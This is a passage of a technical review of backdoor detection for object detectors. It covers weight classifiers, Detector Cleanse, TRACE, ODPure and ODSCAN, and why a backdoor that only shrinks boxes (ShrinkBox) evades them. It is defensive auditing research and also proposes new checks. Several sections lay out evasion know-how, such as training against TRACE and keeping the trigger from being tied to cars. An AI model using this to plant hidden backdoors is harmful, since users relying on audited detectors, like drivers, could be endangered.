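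Weight analysis uses the model's weights instead. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, tested a simple version:

1. List all the model's weights in a fixed order, and subtract those of the public model from which its developer started.
2. Rescale each block of weights, and keep the 25 blocks that best separate clean from backdoored models.
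3. From these, keep the 1,000 individual weights that separate the two groups best.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each weight by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability that the model has a backdoor.

The selection in step 3 can pick up differences between clean and backdoored models that are due to chance. Many models have tens of millions of weights, so if an auditor compared 36 clean models with 36 backdoored ones, some weights would reach a ROC-AUC above 0.8 even if the backdoor had no effect on them. Huster and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing the blocks by how well they work on example models held back from training.

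The order of the weights can also cause trouble, because two networks can do the same calculation with their internal units in a different order. The thousandth weight in one then need not correspond to the thousandth in the other. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point mostly keep the same order, but models trained from scratch don't. Sorting the values within each block solves much of this problem, and it raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on small digit classifiers trained from scratch.

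### Strong in one round, weak in the next

The linear classifier had a ROC-AUC of 0.96 on the hidden models of TrojAI's Round 10, but only 0.52 in the more varied Round 13. Huster and colleagues tried seven versions, and none scored above 0.56.

The classifier also made confident mistakes in Round 13. TrojAI measured the quality of its probabilities with cross-entropy, which penalises such mistakes heavily; lower scores are better. The main version of the classifier scored 0.26 in Round 10 but 1.14 in Round 13, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor.

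Huster and colleagues attribute the failure to differences between the training and test models, which had different distributions and triggers. This mismatch is a better explanation than a shortage of training models. The method generally needs about 50 for each architecture and Round 13 had only about 40, but Round 15, on language models, had just as few, and the classifier scored 0.97. A mismatch doesn't always make the method fail, though. When Huster and colleagues trained it on small clothing classifiers with one kind of trigger and tested it on another, the ROC-AUC stayed between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorted weights.

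Reese and colleagues report results for several other approaches in Round 13, some of which use triggered images as well as the weights:

| Approach | Needs triggered images | ROC-AUC in Round 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on selected weights | No | 0.52 |
| Classifier on weight gradients | Yes | 0.51 |
| Classifier on summary statistics of the weights | No | 0.75 |
| Classifier on which classes the detector confuses | Yes | 0.76 |

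The summary statistics include the largest and smallest weights, averages, and the singular values of the weight matrices. Their 0.75 is a little better than the 0.694 that Cheng and colleagues reported as the best result for weight analysis, but far below ODSCAN's 0.926. The method also lost most of its usual speed advantage, taking about 34 hours to process the Round 13 models, compared with less than an hour in each of the other six rounds that Reese and colleagues list.

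Reese and colleagues also explain why weight analysis gets worse as models grow. A network that needs nearly all its capacity for its main task has little room for a backdoor, so adding one changes the weights conspicuously, whereas a much larger network can spread the same behaviour over many tiny changes. They warn that comparisons between models of different sizes are confounded, because larger models also give the classifier more features to overfit and different architectures may hide backdoors to different degrees.

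A simpler test, which needs no library of backdoored models, adds up the final-layer weights for each class and checks whether one total is an outlier. If a trigger can make a model assign any input to one target class, the final layer often has unusually large positive weights for that class. Like DistScan, the test looks for a class that the model predicts too readily, but it was developed for classifiers, and an attack such as Sponge has no single target class.

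*Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) used more than 30,000 models to evaluate backdoor tests that need no data. It found that the tests failed on most pre-trained models, which developers commonly reuse. The study is about deep learning models in general, but many object detectors also start from a pre-trained network.

Even when weight analysis works, it gives the auditor only a probability that the detector has a backdoor, with no trigger to show the supplier. A sophisticated attacker may also have adjusted the weights to avoid suspicion. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis as a quick first screen and following up with trigger inversion. DistScan could also serve as the first screen for an auditor who has the raw predictions but not the weights, though the inversion would still require the weights.

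## Checking single images while the detector is in use

To use a backdoor, an attacker has to show the detector the trigger. Input checking tries to catch this when it happens. The checker alters each incoming image in small ways, runs the detector again and looks for an unusual pattern in how the predictions change. It doesn't need the model's weights or a guess about what the trigger looks like.

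STRIP, an early method for image classifiers, overlays other content on an image and classifies it again. This usually makes the model less sure about a clean image, but a strong trigger still produces the attacker's class. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, describes the same stability as a sign of a trigger in detectors. But when Chan and colleagues adapted STRIP to a detector by averaging over all the boxes in an image, it missed at least 30% of triggered images at a setting that flagged 5% of clean ones. One abnormal box may not change the average much when the others are normal.

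### Detector Cleanse

Chan and colleagues' own method, Detector Cleanse (2022), therefore tests each box separately:

1. Cut 100 patches from clean, annotated objects of various classes. They can come from a different dataset.
2. Blend each patch into part of a predicted box, which gives 100 altered versions of the box.
3. Run the detector on each version and record the probability it gives to every class.
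4. Calculate the entropy of each set of probabilities, and take the average.
5. Flag the image if the average for any box is unusually low or high, and report where that box is.

Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. With N altered versions, the average is

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σ_c pₙ(c) log₂ pₙ(c)

where pₙ(c) is the probability of class c in version n. The test raises an alarm if H is below m − Δ or above m + Δ. Here m is the typical value for clean boxes and Δ sets how far from it a box may be.

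In the main results m is 0.51, so with Δ = 0.3 the normal range is 0.21 to 0.81. If the detector splits its probability between two classes, a 90% to 10% split has an entropy of 0.47, which is normal. A 98% to 2% split has an entropy of 0.14, which is below the range. That much confidence is suspicious for a box with foreign objects blended into it. Chan and colleagues expect such low entropy when the trigger creates a false object or changes an object's class.

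Disappearance triggers should raise the entropy instead, because they counteract the real object's features and leave the probabilities more even. A split of 60% to 40% gives 0.97, above the range. The test needs a predicted box, but the detector often still produces a low-confidence one for an object that has "disappeared". In Chan and colleagues' experiments, the detector's average confidence in the vanished objects was below 0.22 with the trigger, compared with more than 0.75 without it.

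They tested the method on a Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL VOC, using 500 clean and 500 triggered images for each attack. With Δ = 0.3, the published rates were:

| Attack | Accuracy | Triggered images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| False object | 91.0% | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| Regional misclassification | 88.6% | 6.2% | 5.2% |
| Disappearance | 87.3% | 7.7% | 5.0% |

Accuracy on global misclassification was lower, at 82.6%.

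The error rates are probably twice the reported figures. The three figures in each row add up to 100%, which suggests that both error rates are shares of all 1,000 images rather than of the clean or triggered images separately. If so, the test flagged about 10% of the clean images and missed between 8% and 15% of the triggered ones. Chan and colleagues set Δ at about two standard deviations, and a normally distributed value falls outside that range 4.6% of the time. An image with two boxes would then raise a false alarm about 9% of the time, which is close to the 10% estimate. At that rate, a camera that takes ten pictures a second would set off roughly one false alarm every second.

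### How TRACE works

*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced TRACE, which combines a test for triggers that make the detector report something false with a test for triggers that hide objects. Some of the team also helped design the Detector Collapse attacks.

**Changing the background.** Detectors rely partly on context. About 90% of the balls in COCO appear on sports fields, for example, so a detector may give a ball in a kitchen a lower confidence score. An attacker usually puts the trigger on many different scenes, so the detector learns to recognise it anywhere. Zhang and colleagues cut out a person, a dog and a trigger that the detector reported as a person, and pasted them onto ten backgrounds. Only the trigger's confidence score stayed steady in all three detectors they tried.

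Cutting out every object would be slow, so TRACE blends a whole new scene faintly into the image:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αδ

where x is the image, δ is the new scene and α is its opacity. In one demonstration α was 0.15. TRACE repeats this with 30 scenes and calculates the variance of each object's confidence. The lowest variance in the image becomes its background score, V_B, so a single object that is too stable can make the image suspicious.

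Stop signs are difficult for TRACE because they all look alike, and a clean detector recognises them almost anywhere. TRACE therefore compares each object with a reference picture of its class and ignores objects that match it too closely.

Because a hidden object has no confidence score to measure, TRACE pastes stop signs into the image at many positions and records how confidently the detector finds them. On a clean image, the confidence hardly changes from one position to another. Near a disappearance trigger, it drops sharply but recovers when the stop sign covers the trigger. Covering the trigger can also make the missing objects reappear. TRACE measures both effects over 50 rounds of random placements, and the variance of the results is the foreground score, V_F.

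The two scores are combined as

Trace(x) = σ(V_F) − σ(V_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

and TRACE flags the image if the result exceeds a threshold γ. These invented values show how it works:

| Image | V_B | V_F | Trace(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.050 | 0.020 | −0.007 |
| Trigger creates a false object | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.003 |
| Trigger hides an object | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.037 |

Because σ always rises with its input, setting γ to 0 means flagging every image in which V_F is larger than V_B. Zhang and colleagues suggest this setting for users who have no way to choose a threshold, and report that its average F1 score (which accounts for both missed triggers and false alarms) was still higher than Detector Cleanse's at its best threshold.

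The two tests don't have equal weight in the formula. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 0.25 and σ(V_B) can only range from 0.50 to 0.56, while V_F has no such limit. A threshold well above 0 would therefore catch mainly disappearance triggers.

### What the TRACE experiments found

Zhang and colleagues used COCO, PASCAL VOC and TrojAI's artificial traffic signs, with YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and DETR. They tested the four *BadDet* attacks, Blinding, the zero-size-box attack by Luo and colleagues, and a "clean-image" attack, which changes only the annotations and uses a combination of ordinary objects as its trigger. None of the seven attacks shrinks a box while leaving the object detected.

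The table gives the average ROC-AUC over the seven attacks, here for telling triggered images from clean ones.

| Dataset | Detector | TRACE | Detector Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | YOLOv5 | 0.900 | 0.657 |
| COCO | DETR | 0.824 | 0.635 |
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | 0.849 | 0.633 |
| VOC | YOLOv5 | 0.895 | 0.649 |
| VOC | DETR | 0.818 | 0.628 |
| Traffic signs | YOLOv5 | 0.914 | 0.651 |

These six combinations account for 42 backdoored models. The paper's conclusion mentions 63, which would cover all nine combinations of dataset and detector. Four methods borrowed from image classification (STRIP, TeCo, FreqDetector and SCALE-UP) did worse than Detector Cleanse, averaging about 0.46 to 0.60.

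TRACE was clearly the best of the six, but it is not accurate enough to trust on a single image. On COCO, its ROC-AUC for the clean-image attack was 0.817 with YOLOv5 and about 0.75 with the other two detectors. According to the paper's *Supplementary Material* (2025), the team made sure every attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, so TRACE might do worse on weaker backdoors, such as the original global misclassification attack.

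Detector Cleanse did far worse here than in its original test. Chan and colleagues had not released code, so Zhang and colleagues wrote their own version from the paper. Differences between the two versions could explain some of the gap. Zhang and colleagues also object that users of Detector Cleanse must know the type of attack to choose a criterion. The original rule doesn't seem to require this, because it flags entropy that is too low or too high.

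With 30 backgrounds and 50 rounds of stop signs, TRACE runs the detector about 80 extra times per image. Zhang and colleagues list the added time as a limitation. An auditor could avoid the delay by recording images and checking a sample later.

### Attackers who know about TRACE

Zhang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method. They added a term to the training loss that pushes the model to give triggered and clean images the same background and foreground scores. The weight λ sets how strongly it does so. Each cell shows TRACE's ROC-AUC, followed by the ASR:

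| Attack | λ = 0.00001 | λ = 0.0001 | λ = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False object | 0.942, 98% | 0.747, 84% | 0.620, 73% |
| Disappearance | 0.851, 89% | 0.576, 75% | 0.594, 58% |
| Regional misclassification | 0.929, 95% | 0.702, 81% | 0.614, 68% |

The paper concludes that TRACE is robust because evading it makes the attack less effective. That seems too generous, since at the middle setting the disappearance attack still hid three objects in four, while TRACE did little better than chance. An attacker might accept a weaker attack that is harder to detect. However, this way of evading TRACE requires control of the training process, so someone who can only poison the data can't use it.

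Other triggers can avoid an input checker without any special training. In *CIS-BA*, where the trigger is a spatial relation between two objects, Detector Cleanse flagged 5 of 30 triggered images in the misclassification attack and 1 of 30 in the disappearance attack. The second result is no better than its false-alarm rate on clean images. According to the paper, blending in other objects breaks the relation, so the backdoor stops working during the test and the entropy looks normal. *CIS-BA* does not report a test of TRACE, but TRACE kept some ability to detect the clean-image attack, which is the nearest comparison.

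### Cleaning the image instead

*ODPure*, from September 2026, removes the trigger's effect instead of raising an alarm. It makes 45 damaged copies of each image, using 15 kinds of damage (such as blur, noise and artificial snow) at three strengths. An image-restoration model repairs each copy, and the detector runs on all of them. ODPure then groups boxes of the same class that lie close together, discards small groups (normally those with fewer than about ten boxes) and keeps the most confident box from each remaining group.

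This relies on triggers being fragile, which is compatible with the stability that TRACE looks for because the two involve different changes to the image. A faint new background leaves the trigger's pattern visible, while blur can destroy it. In one of *ODPure*'s tests, moderate blur reduced a disappearance attack's success rate to 34.5%, but changing the contrast had almost no effect.

With a chessboard trigger, ODPure reduced the success rate of false-object attacks from 65–100% to 0%. Misclassification attacks still succeeded 1.5% to 17% of the time, and disappearance attacks 19% to 28%. A picture of a Poké Ball, the same kind of trigger that ShrinkBox used, was harder to remove. With this trigger, false-object attacks succeeded 7% to 29% of the time and misclassification attacks 20% to 46%.

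An auditor could turn ODPure into a checker by comparing its boxes with the detector's original ones and flagging images where an object appears, vanishes or changes class. *ODPure* reports only mAP and ASR, so it's unclear how many false alarms this would cause. It compares its method with Detector Cleanse in the text but not in an experiment, and TRACE isn't among the methods it compares against.

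### From flagged images to a verdict on the model

An input checker can detect a backdoor only if someone shows the detector an image containing the trigger. If one image in a million contains the trigger, a sample of 100,000 images has only about a 10% chance of including at least one. An attacker may also wait for a particular day, so months without a suspicious image are weak evidence that the model is clean. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of backdoors built into a model's structure, treats monitoring as a supplement to pre-deployment tests because some backdoors respond only to rare inputs.

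When few images contain a trigger, a single alarm is weak evidence that an image has one. Suppose 20 of 100,000 images contain a trigger, and the checker flags 90% of those and 10% of clean images. It will flag 18 triggered images and about 10,000 clean ones, so a flagged image has only about a 0.2% chance of containing the trigger.

A group of flagged images is much more informative than a single one. Suppose the auditor finds the same sticker in 18 flagged images and only 2 unflagged ones. That split would almost never happen by chance. The auditor must compare flagged images with unflagged ones because a company logo could appear in many flagged images just by being common. The system must also save the images it flags so that the auditor has this evidence.

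The auditor can start looking for the shared pattern in the boxes that Detector Cleanse reports, or in the places where the detector's confidence in TRACE's stop signs suddenly drops. The pattern won't always look the same. In *DETOUR*, the trigger is a mug photographed from many angles, and it worked about 91% of the time on average across positions in the image. Software that compares pixels could miss such a trigger, so the auditor should also look for recurring objects.

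*Beyond Small Patches* (2026) describes TRIM, a method for finding a trigger within a single image. TRIM picks out candidate regions, alters them and checks whether the model's prediction changes. It also stores regions from earlier images, which helps it recognise a trigger that has appeared before. TRIM is for image classifiers, but an auditor could apply the same idea to a detector by covering one region at a time and checking whether the predicted boxes change.

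A shared pattern may not be a trigger, because it could be something like a stop sign, which a clean detector also recognises with unusual stability. *DeBackdoor* points out that an auditor can check a candidate trigger by applying it to a few example inputs and running the model. For a detector, this is the paired test described earlier. A positive result is good evidence of a backdoor, and the auditor can show the supplier how to reproduce the result.

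If a paired test shows no effect, the model may still be poisoned, since the auditor may have copied only part of the trigger. Pasting an umbrella into a random corner wouldn't activate a backdoor like the one in *CIS-BA*. The auditor would have to notice that the flagged images show people holding umbrellas overhead and recreate that arrangement.

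## Why a change of box size escapes these tests

An auditor who knows the ShrinkBox trigger can expose the backdoor by comparing box sizes with and without it. An auditor who doesn't know it has to rely on trigger inversion, clean-image tests or checks on single images, and no published study seems to have tried any of these on ShrinkBox. Shahzad and colleagues call for stronger defences but don't test one. Any prediction about whether the existing methods would work therefore rests mostly on what each one measures.

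The closest experiments are these:

| Method | What it measures | Closest attack tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODSCAN | Class probabilities of candidate boxes | Box moved by its own size | Found 15 of 15 models |
| Module inconsistency analysis | Gap between two class scores | Zero-size boxes | Higher average scores for backdoored models, on triggered images |
| TRACE | Changes in confidence, new detections | Zero-size boxes | ROC-AUC of 0.79 to 0.87 on COCO |
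| Detector Cleanse | Entropy of class probabilities | Zero-size boxes | ROC-AUC of about 0.66 on COCO |
| DistScan | Each class's share of predictions | None that edits only boxes | None |
| Size ratio with a known trigger | Box area relative to a second detector's | Boxes 5% to 20% smaller in each direction | ROC-AUC of 1.00 on PASCAL VOC with 2% or 3% of boxes altered |

Luo and colleagues' zero-size attack is a poor stand-in for ShrinkBox because it trains the detector to overlook the object, which changes the class scores. Good results on it, such as those Zhang and colleagues report for TRACE, don't show that a method can detect a box of the wrong size.

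The last row is more relevant. Koda and Morikawa tried their watermark with both shrunken and enlarged boxes, and on VOC a 5% reduction in width and height was enough for perfect separation. With only 1% of the boxes altered, shrinking them by 20% was easier to detect (0.92) than enlarging them by 20% (0.67). So a change of size isn't inherently hard to find, but their test requires knowing which objects act as the trigger.

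### Why ODSCAN's search would miss it

ODSCAN's definition of an attack allows the new box to have a different size, so in principle it covers ShrinkBox. Cheng and colleagues add that the definition summarises existing attacks and may not cover future ones.

The search covers fewer attacks than the definition does. In a size-only attack on cars, the victim class and the target class are both "car", and ODSCAN tries only pairs of different classes. Adding the car-car pair wouldn't help, because the search would then look for a patch that makes the candidate boxes around a car count as "car", and the best candidates already do so without a patch.

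A moved box keeps its class too, but ODSCAN can treat the move as two changes of class because the old and new boxes are far apart. Its loss groups all candidates whose IoU with the true box is at least 0.5 into one neighbourhood. A box that moves by its own width has an IoU of 0 with the original, so the search can push the whole neighbourhood towards "background" while the new box, which lies outside it, stays a "car".

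ShrinkBox's box for a car 20 metres away has an IoU of 0.64 with the original, so it lies inside the neighbourhood. A search for a patch that turns "car" into "background" would therefore score patches on whether they suppress the shrunken box as well. The real trigger would score poorly because the detector still confidently labels that box "car", and the search would move towards a patch that hides the car altogether. A search in the other direction, from "background" to "car", would fail because no new car appears outside the neighbourhood.

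If a box slides sideways by a fraction s of its width, its IoU with the original is (1 − s)/(1 + s), which falls below 0.5 once s exceeds a third. If the box instead shrinks to a fraction r of its height and width, the IoU is r², which falls below 0.5 once each dimension has shrunk by more than about 29%. In the simplified ShrinkBox example, only the boxes of cars nearer than about 12 metres shrink that much. ODSCAN might therefore have some chance of detecting the attack if the auditor gave it pictures of very close cars, but nobody seems to have tried this.

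A size-only backdoor could still leave a faint trace in the class scores. Cheng and colleagues describe training a detector to give the object's class to the candidate that best fits an annotated box, and to label other candidates as background. On a poisoned image, the best fit may be a slightly smaller candidate than usual, and the detector may learn to label the one that fits the whole car as background. Both candidates are in the same neighbourhood, though, so ODSCAN's sum would mix the two effects. The detector may not even need to change any class scores, because it can still label the same candidate a "car" and predict a smaller box for it.

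Django has a similar blind spot. It gives most weight to candidates that are close to changing class, and here none has to.

### Clean images give little away

DistScan compares the mix of classes in a detector's raw predictions with the mix in its training data. ShrinkBox changes no class labels, so the poisoned dataset has the same mix as the clean one. Poisoned training might still disturb the predictions slightly, since the same weights produce classes and boxes, but there is no obvious reason for it to shift them towards any particular class.

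Wang and colleagues say they ignore the position and scale of boxes because these have no natural reference. The training data's class frequencies provide a reference for classes, but the right box size depends on what is in the picture.

Even a published average box size would be of little use in detecting the attack. At a poisoning ratio of 4%, ShrinkBox alters 592 of the 35,450 boxes in the training set. If each lost a fifth of its height, the average height in the set would fall by about 0.3%, and two clean detectors could easily differ by more than that.

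The published version of module inconsistency analysis also cannot detect a change in box size. For each region, Zhang's algorithm extracts the class score and the box from the second network but uses only the score. An auditor could also compare the boxes by checking how much the second network shrinks the regions from the proposal network.

This might not work, because both networks learn box positions from the same poisoned annotations. If both learn to shrink the boxes around triggered cars, their boxes will agree. The comparison would also need triggered images, and it couldn't be used on ShrinkBox's detectors, which are all versions of YOLO and have no proposal network.

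Meta-classifiers depend less on class labels. They learn from example models, so they could in principle learn to recognise a size-only backdoor if some of those models contained one. Their results on other attacks are not encouraging. Cheng and colleagues adapted MNTD and Universal Litmus Patterns to TrojAI's detectors and got average ROC-AUCs of 0.73 and 0.61 in cross-validation. MNTD did worst on the artificial traffic signs, where each detector had learned a different selection of signs.

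The auditor would also have to build the library of examples, because Shahzad and colleagues' collection has only one clean detector for each YOLO model, which is far too few to learn from.

### Class scores that need not change

Detector Cleanse checks for unusual entropy in a box's class probabilities. When a car carries the ShrinkBox trigger, its poisoned annotation still has the correct class, so the attack does not require any change in that entropy.

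ShrinkBox could accidentally cause an effect that these tests pick up. In its training data, the Poké Ball appears only on cars, so a detector could learn to treat it as evidence of a car. A triggered car would then keep its class unusually well when foreign objects cover part of it, which Detector Cleanse might pick up, or when the background changes, which TRACE might pick up. The effect may be tiny, because most cars are easy to recognise without a Poké Ball.

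An auditor who has the trigger could test whether the detector associates it with cars by pasting it onto an empty road and checking whether the detector reports a car. An attacker could prevent this association by also pasting the trigger onto pedestrians and cyclists in the training images, without changing their boxes.

TRACE's stop-sign test is designed to find triggers that hide objects, and ShrinkBox hides nothing. A stop sign near the trigger might get a smaller box, but TRACE doesn't measure the box.

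Confidence would not necessarily reveal a poor fit either. The original YOLO learns to give lower confidence to boxes that fit badly, but on a poisoned image it would learn what a good fit is from the altered box.

Zhang and colleagues call TRACE universal because they treat every attack as adding a false detection, removing a true one, or both. That classification depends on what counts as a true detection. At the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, the shrunken box at 20 metres counts as one, so the attack neither adds a false detection nor removes a true one.

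A shrunken box could survive *ODPure*, even though this defence weakens the trigger. If blur disables the trigger in some of the repaired copies of an image, a group of nearby boxes could contain both normal and shrunken ones. ODPure keeps the most confident box in the group, which might be a shrunken one. A wide spread of box heights within the group would be a useful warning, but ODPure doesn't check for it.

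Covering the trigger may give a clearer signal. An auditor could slide a plain patch across each car and record the height of the car's box at each position. When the patch covers the Poké Ball, the box should grow by 25%, from 80 pixels to about 100. With a clean detector, hiding part of a car would more often shrink the box or leave it unchanged. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* describes related methods, such as Februus, that remove suspicious regions before detection. Auditors could adapt such a method to detect changes in box size by comparing heights before and after the removal.

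### Experiments that leave the attack out

The way researchers select models can also exclude size-only attacks. Wang and colleagues kept a backdoored model only if its mAP at an IoU of 0.5 was above 0.6 on clean images and below 0.05 on triggered ones. This is a sensible way to discard failed attacks when the attacker wants to ruin detection across the whole scene.

The rule would have discarded even a perfect ShrinkBox detector as a failed attack. If all the cars are 20 metres away, the detector's shrunken boxes score 1 at this threshold against both the true boxes and the altered ones. To qualify against the true boxes, a size-only attack would have to cut nearly every box to less than half its area.

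It would also have to do this for nearly every class. PASCAL VOC has 20 classes, so if a detector has an average precision of 0.70 on each and an attack reduces one of them to zero, the detector's mAP falls only to 0.665.

The definition of a successful attack can also cause a test to miss a change of box size. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) try to repair backdoored detectors. They count a misclassification attack as successful if the detector reports the wrong class, and a disappearance attack as successful if it no longer reports the right one, both at an IoU of 0.5. The shrunken box at 20 metres has the right class and enough overlap, so both success rates would be 0% before any repair.

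The three types of attack in *ODPure* leave a similar gap, because none of them covers a real object with the right label but a box of the wrong size.

### Searching for a patch that shrinks boxes

Trigger inversion could look for a change of size directly. One possible loss, which nobody seems to have tested on ShrinkBox, is

minimise: average of ln(h(x′)/h(x)) + λ · max(0, s(x) − s(x′)) + β‖m‖₁

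Here x is a clean image, x′ is the same image with the patch, h is the predicted height of an object's box, and s is the detector's confidence in the object's true class. The first term falls as the box shrinks. The second penalises patches that lower this confidence, and the third penalises large patches, as in Neural Cleanse.

The second term keeps the search from selecting a patch that merely hides the object. Suppose λ is 1 and the detector's normal confidence is 0.9. A patch that shrinks the box to 80% of its height and keeps the confidence at 0.9 contributes ln 0.8, or −0.22. A patch that shrinks the box to 70% but lowers the confidence to 0.4 contributes −0.36 + 0.50 = 0.14, so the search selects the first patch. The auditor should also cap the benefit from shrinking, perhaps at half the height, or the search may select patches that produce absurdly small boxes.

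This search is easier than ODSCAN's in one respect, because the auditor doesn't have to guess a target class. COCO therefore needs 80 searches instead of 6,320, or 160 if the auditor also looks for patches that enlarge boxes. The predicted height also changes smoothly with the image, at least before the filters.

The search should use only the candidates that belong to the chosen object. Dunnett and colleagues do this when they generate disturbed images for their repair method, because thousands of unrelated candidates would obscure the signal. They also leave out the part of the loss that measures box errors, because disturbing the boxes distracts from the search when the attack changes or hides a class. A search for a size-only backdoor would need to include that part.

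To detect ShrinkBox, the search patch should also scale with the object. ODSCAN's search square has a fixed width, usually 5% to 10% of the image. The ShrinkBox trigger is always 40% as high as the car's box, so its height is 80 pixels on a box 200 pixels high and 16 pixels on a box 40 pixels high.

Once the search has found a patch, the auditor should run the whole detector and measure the final boxes, because a backdoor that shrinks some candidate boxes is harmless if the detector still outputs a box of normal size.

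### How far harmless patches shrink a box

A patch 40% as high as a car covers a lot of the car, and an optimised patch might shrink the box in a clean detector too. The same problem arose in ODSCAN with changes of class, where the best patches worked about 42% of the time on clean models. There seems to be no published equivalent for changes of size.

The auditor could get a baseline by running the same search on clean detectors of the same design. If the best patches shrink boxes by 5% to 12% in 20 clean detectors, a 20% reduction in the suspect model would stand out, but a 10% reduction would not. ShrinkBox takes only about 9% off the height of a car 50 metres away, so the search should use nearby cars.

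The pattern of shrinkage across distances could help to separate a backdoor from an ordinary patch effect. ShrinkBox changes a height h to h′ = kh/(k + 5h), which rearranges to

1/h′ − 1/h = 5/k

The right-hand side is the same for every car. A patch that simply confuses the detector has no reason to follow this rule, and if it always covers the same share of the car, it might shrink every box by a similar percentage. With k = 2,000, the two patterns look like this:

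| Distance | Normal height | ShrinkBox | Every box 20% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 200 px | 133 px | 160 px |
| 20 m | 100 px | 80 px | 80 px |
| 50 m | 40 px | 36 px | 32 px |

The difference 1/h′ − 1/h is 0.0025 in every row for ShrinkBox. For the other patch, it rises from about 0.0013 at 10 metres to 0.0063 at 50 metres. A constant difference from a reconstructed patch would be strong evidence that someone had designed the effect to add a fixed distance. An attacker could instead shrink every box by the same percentage, so a model without this pattern could still be poisoned.

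### Checking the box against something else

An auditor can also compare the size of a box with an independent measurement of the same object. The auditor doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like, but the trigger has to be in view, so this check works better on recordings from real use than in a scan before deployment.

Lidar provides the most direct comparison, which Shahzad and colleagues in effect made when they checked DECADE's estimates against KITTI's measured distances. A single car is weaker evidence than several, because the distance curve they fitted to box heights is normally off by an average of 1.69 metres. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.1 metres. An alarm for cars that seem at least 4.2 metres too far away would then catch about 64% of cars that the trigger makes seem 5 metres farther away, and flag about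 2% of ordinary ones. Averaging over nine different triggered cars would give much clearer evidence, because the standard deviation would fall to 0.7 metres.

The systems that ShrinkBox targets don't have lidar, but an auditor could fit it to a test car. A pair of cameras would be cheaper. Stereo vision calculates distance from how far an object shifts between the two images, not from its size. With cameras half a metre apart and a focal length of 700 pixels, a car shifts by 17.5 pixels at 20 metres and by 14 pixels at 25 metres, a difference that is easy to measure. Between 50 and 55 metres, the difference is only 0.6 pixels.

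Tracking a car over time helps little if the trigger is always visible. ShrinkBox then adds about 5 metres to the car's estimated distance in every frame, so the car appears to approach at the right speed, and the sequence of boxes looks just like that of a real car 5 metres farther away. A tracker could catch the moment when the trigger comes into view. At ten frames a second and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the distance should fall by 1 metre per frame, so a sudden increase of about 4 metres would be conspicuous.

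An auditor can check the box itself with a segmentation model. If the model's outline of a car is 100 pixels high and the box is only 80, something is wrong. The model should be separate from the detector being audited. Mask R-CNN, one of the detectors that Zhang tested, draws its outlines inside the boxes it predicts, so a shrunken box would cut off the outline too. Partly hidden cars are best left out, because the outline covers only what is visible.

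Estimating the depth of every pixel is another option. Shahzad and colleagues reject it for use in a car because MonoDepth, one of the more efficient models, needs 11.6 billion operations per image, compared with 8.3 million for DECADE. An auditor who processes recordings overnight has time for the extra computation. *BadDepth* shows that depth models can also be backdoored, so their estimates shouldn't be trusted blindly.

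Comparing the suspect detector's boxes with a second detector's is probably the simplest check. Koda and Morikawa's score does this, but the auditor must know which objects carry the trigger to compute it. An auditor who doesn't know could list the objects whose boxes differ most between the two detectors and look for something they share. The second detector must be trained on different data, or it may have learned the same backdoor.

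Apart from Koda and Morikawa's score and the comparison with measured distances, none of these checks seems to have a published test on a backdoor that changes only box size.

### Would fine-tuning remove it?

Cheng and colleagues report a result that looks promising for people who only want to remove a ShrinkBox backdoor. They fine-tuned backdoored SSD and Faster R-CNN models on clean images of artificial traffic signs. This worked against backdoors that move a box, but failed against those that cause misclassification or false objects. When they also added reconstructed triggers to the images, with the correct boxes and labels, the attack success rate fell to almost 0% for all three kinds of backdoor.

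The watermark, which changes only the size of boxes, is evidence that backdoors in a box's geometry are not generally easy to remove. Fine-tuning on correct annotations generally left it in place unless the detector also became much less accurate. The two experiments differ in their triggers, detectors and data, so either could be the better guide to ShrinkBox.

There is some reason to think it is the watermark. A detector that moves a box by its own size has to report an object where there is none, and every clean image trains it not to do that. A shrunken box still lies on a real car, and the detector already gets the boxes right for cars without the trigger, so fine-tuning on clean images does little to weaken the backdoor. This is only a guess, since Cheng and colleagues don't explain their result.

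Fine-tuning has had mixed results against other attacks. It only partly repaired Zhang's four detectors with the zero-size backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues tested several standard repair methods on misclassification and disappearance attacks, using about 5% of the clean training data. The best method still left a median attack success rate of 94.5% on VOC and 65.3% on traffic signs.

Their own method reduced these figures to 16.3% and 3.7%. It disturbs the image so that the detector misnames or misses an object, then trains the detector to score the true class above the detection threshold and all other classes below it. A shrunken "car" box already meets both conditions. The method also trains on the true boxes in the disturbed images, which might help a little, but its disturbances aren't designed to change the size of the predicted box. A version for ShrinkBox would use patches or disturbances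 that shrink the predicted box, paired with the correct annotation.

Even a partial repair could help an auditor. Suppose fine-tuning a copy of the detector weakens the backdoor, so that the copy draws a box 90 pixels high around a triggered car where the original draws one 80 pixels high. The two models would still agree closely on ordinary cars, so the auditor could run both on recorded images and inspect the cars whose box heights differ by 10% or more. Shahzad and colleagues' 54 poisoned detectors would be good models to test this on.

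## What a verdict on the model says about its training set

A paired test can establish that a detector has a backdoor, but not that someone poisoned its training data, because an attacker can plant a backdoor without touching the data. A detector trained on poisoned images can also pass every test, so passing doesn't show that the data is clean.

### Where a backdoor can come from

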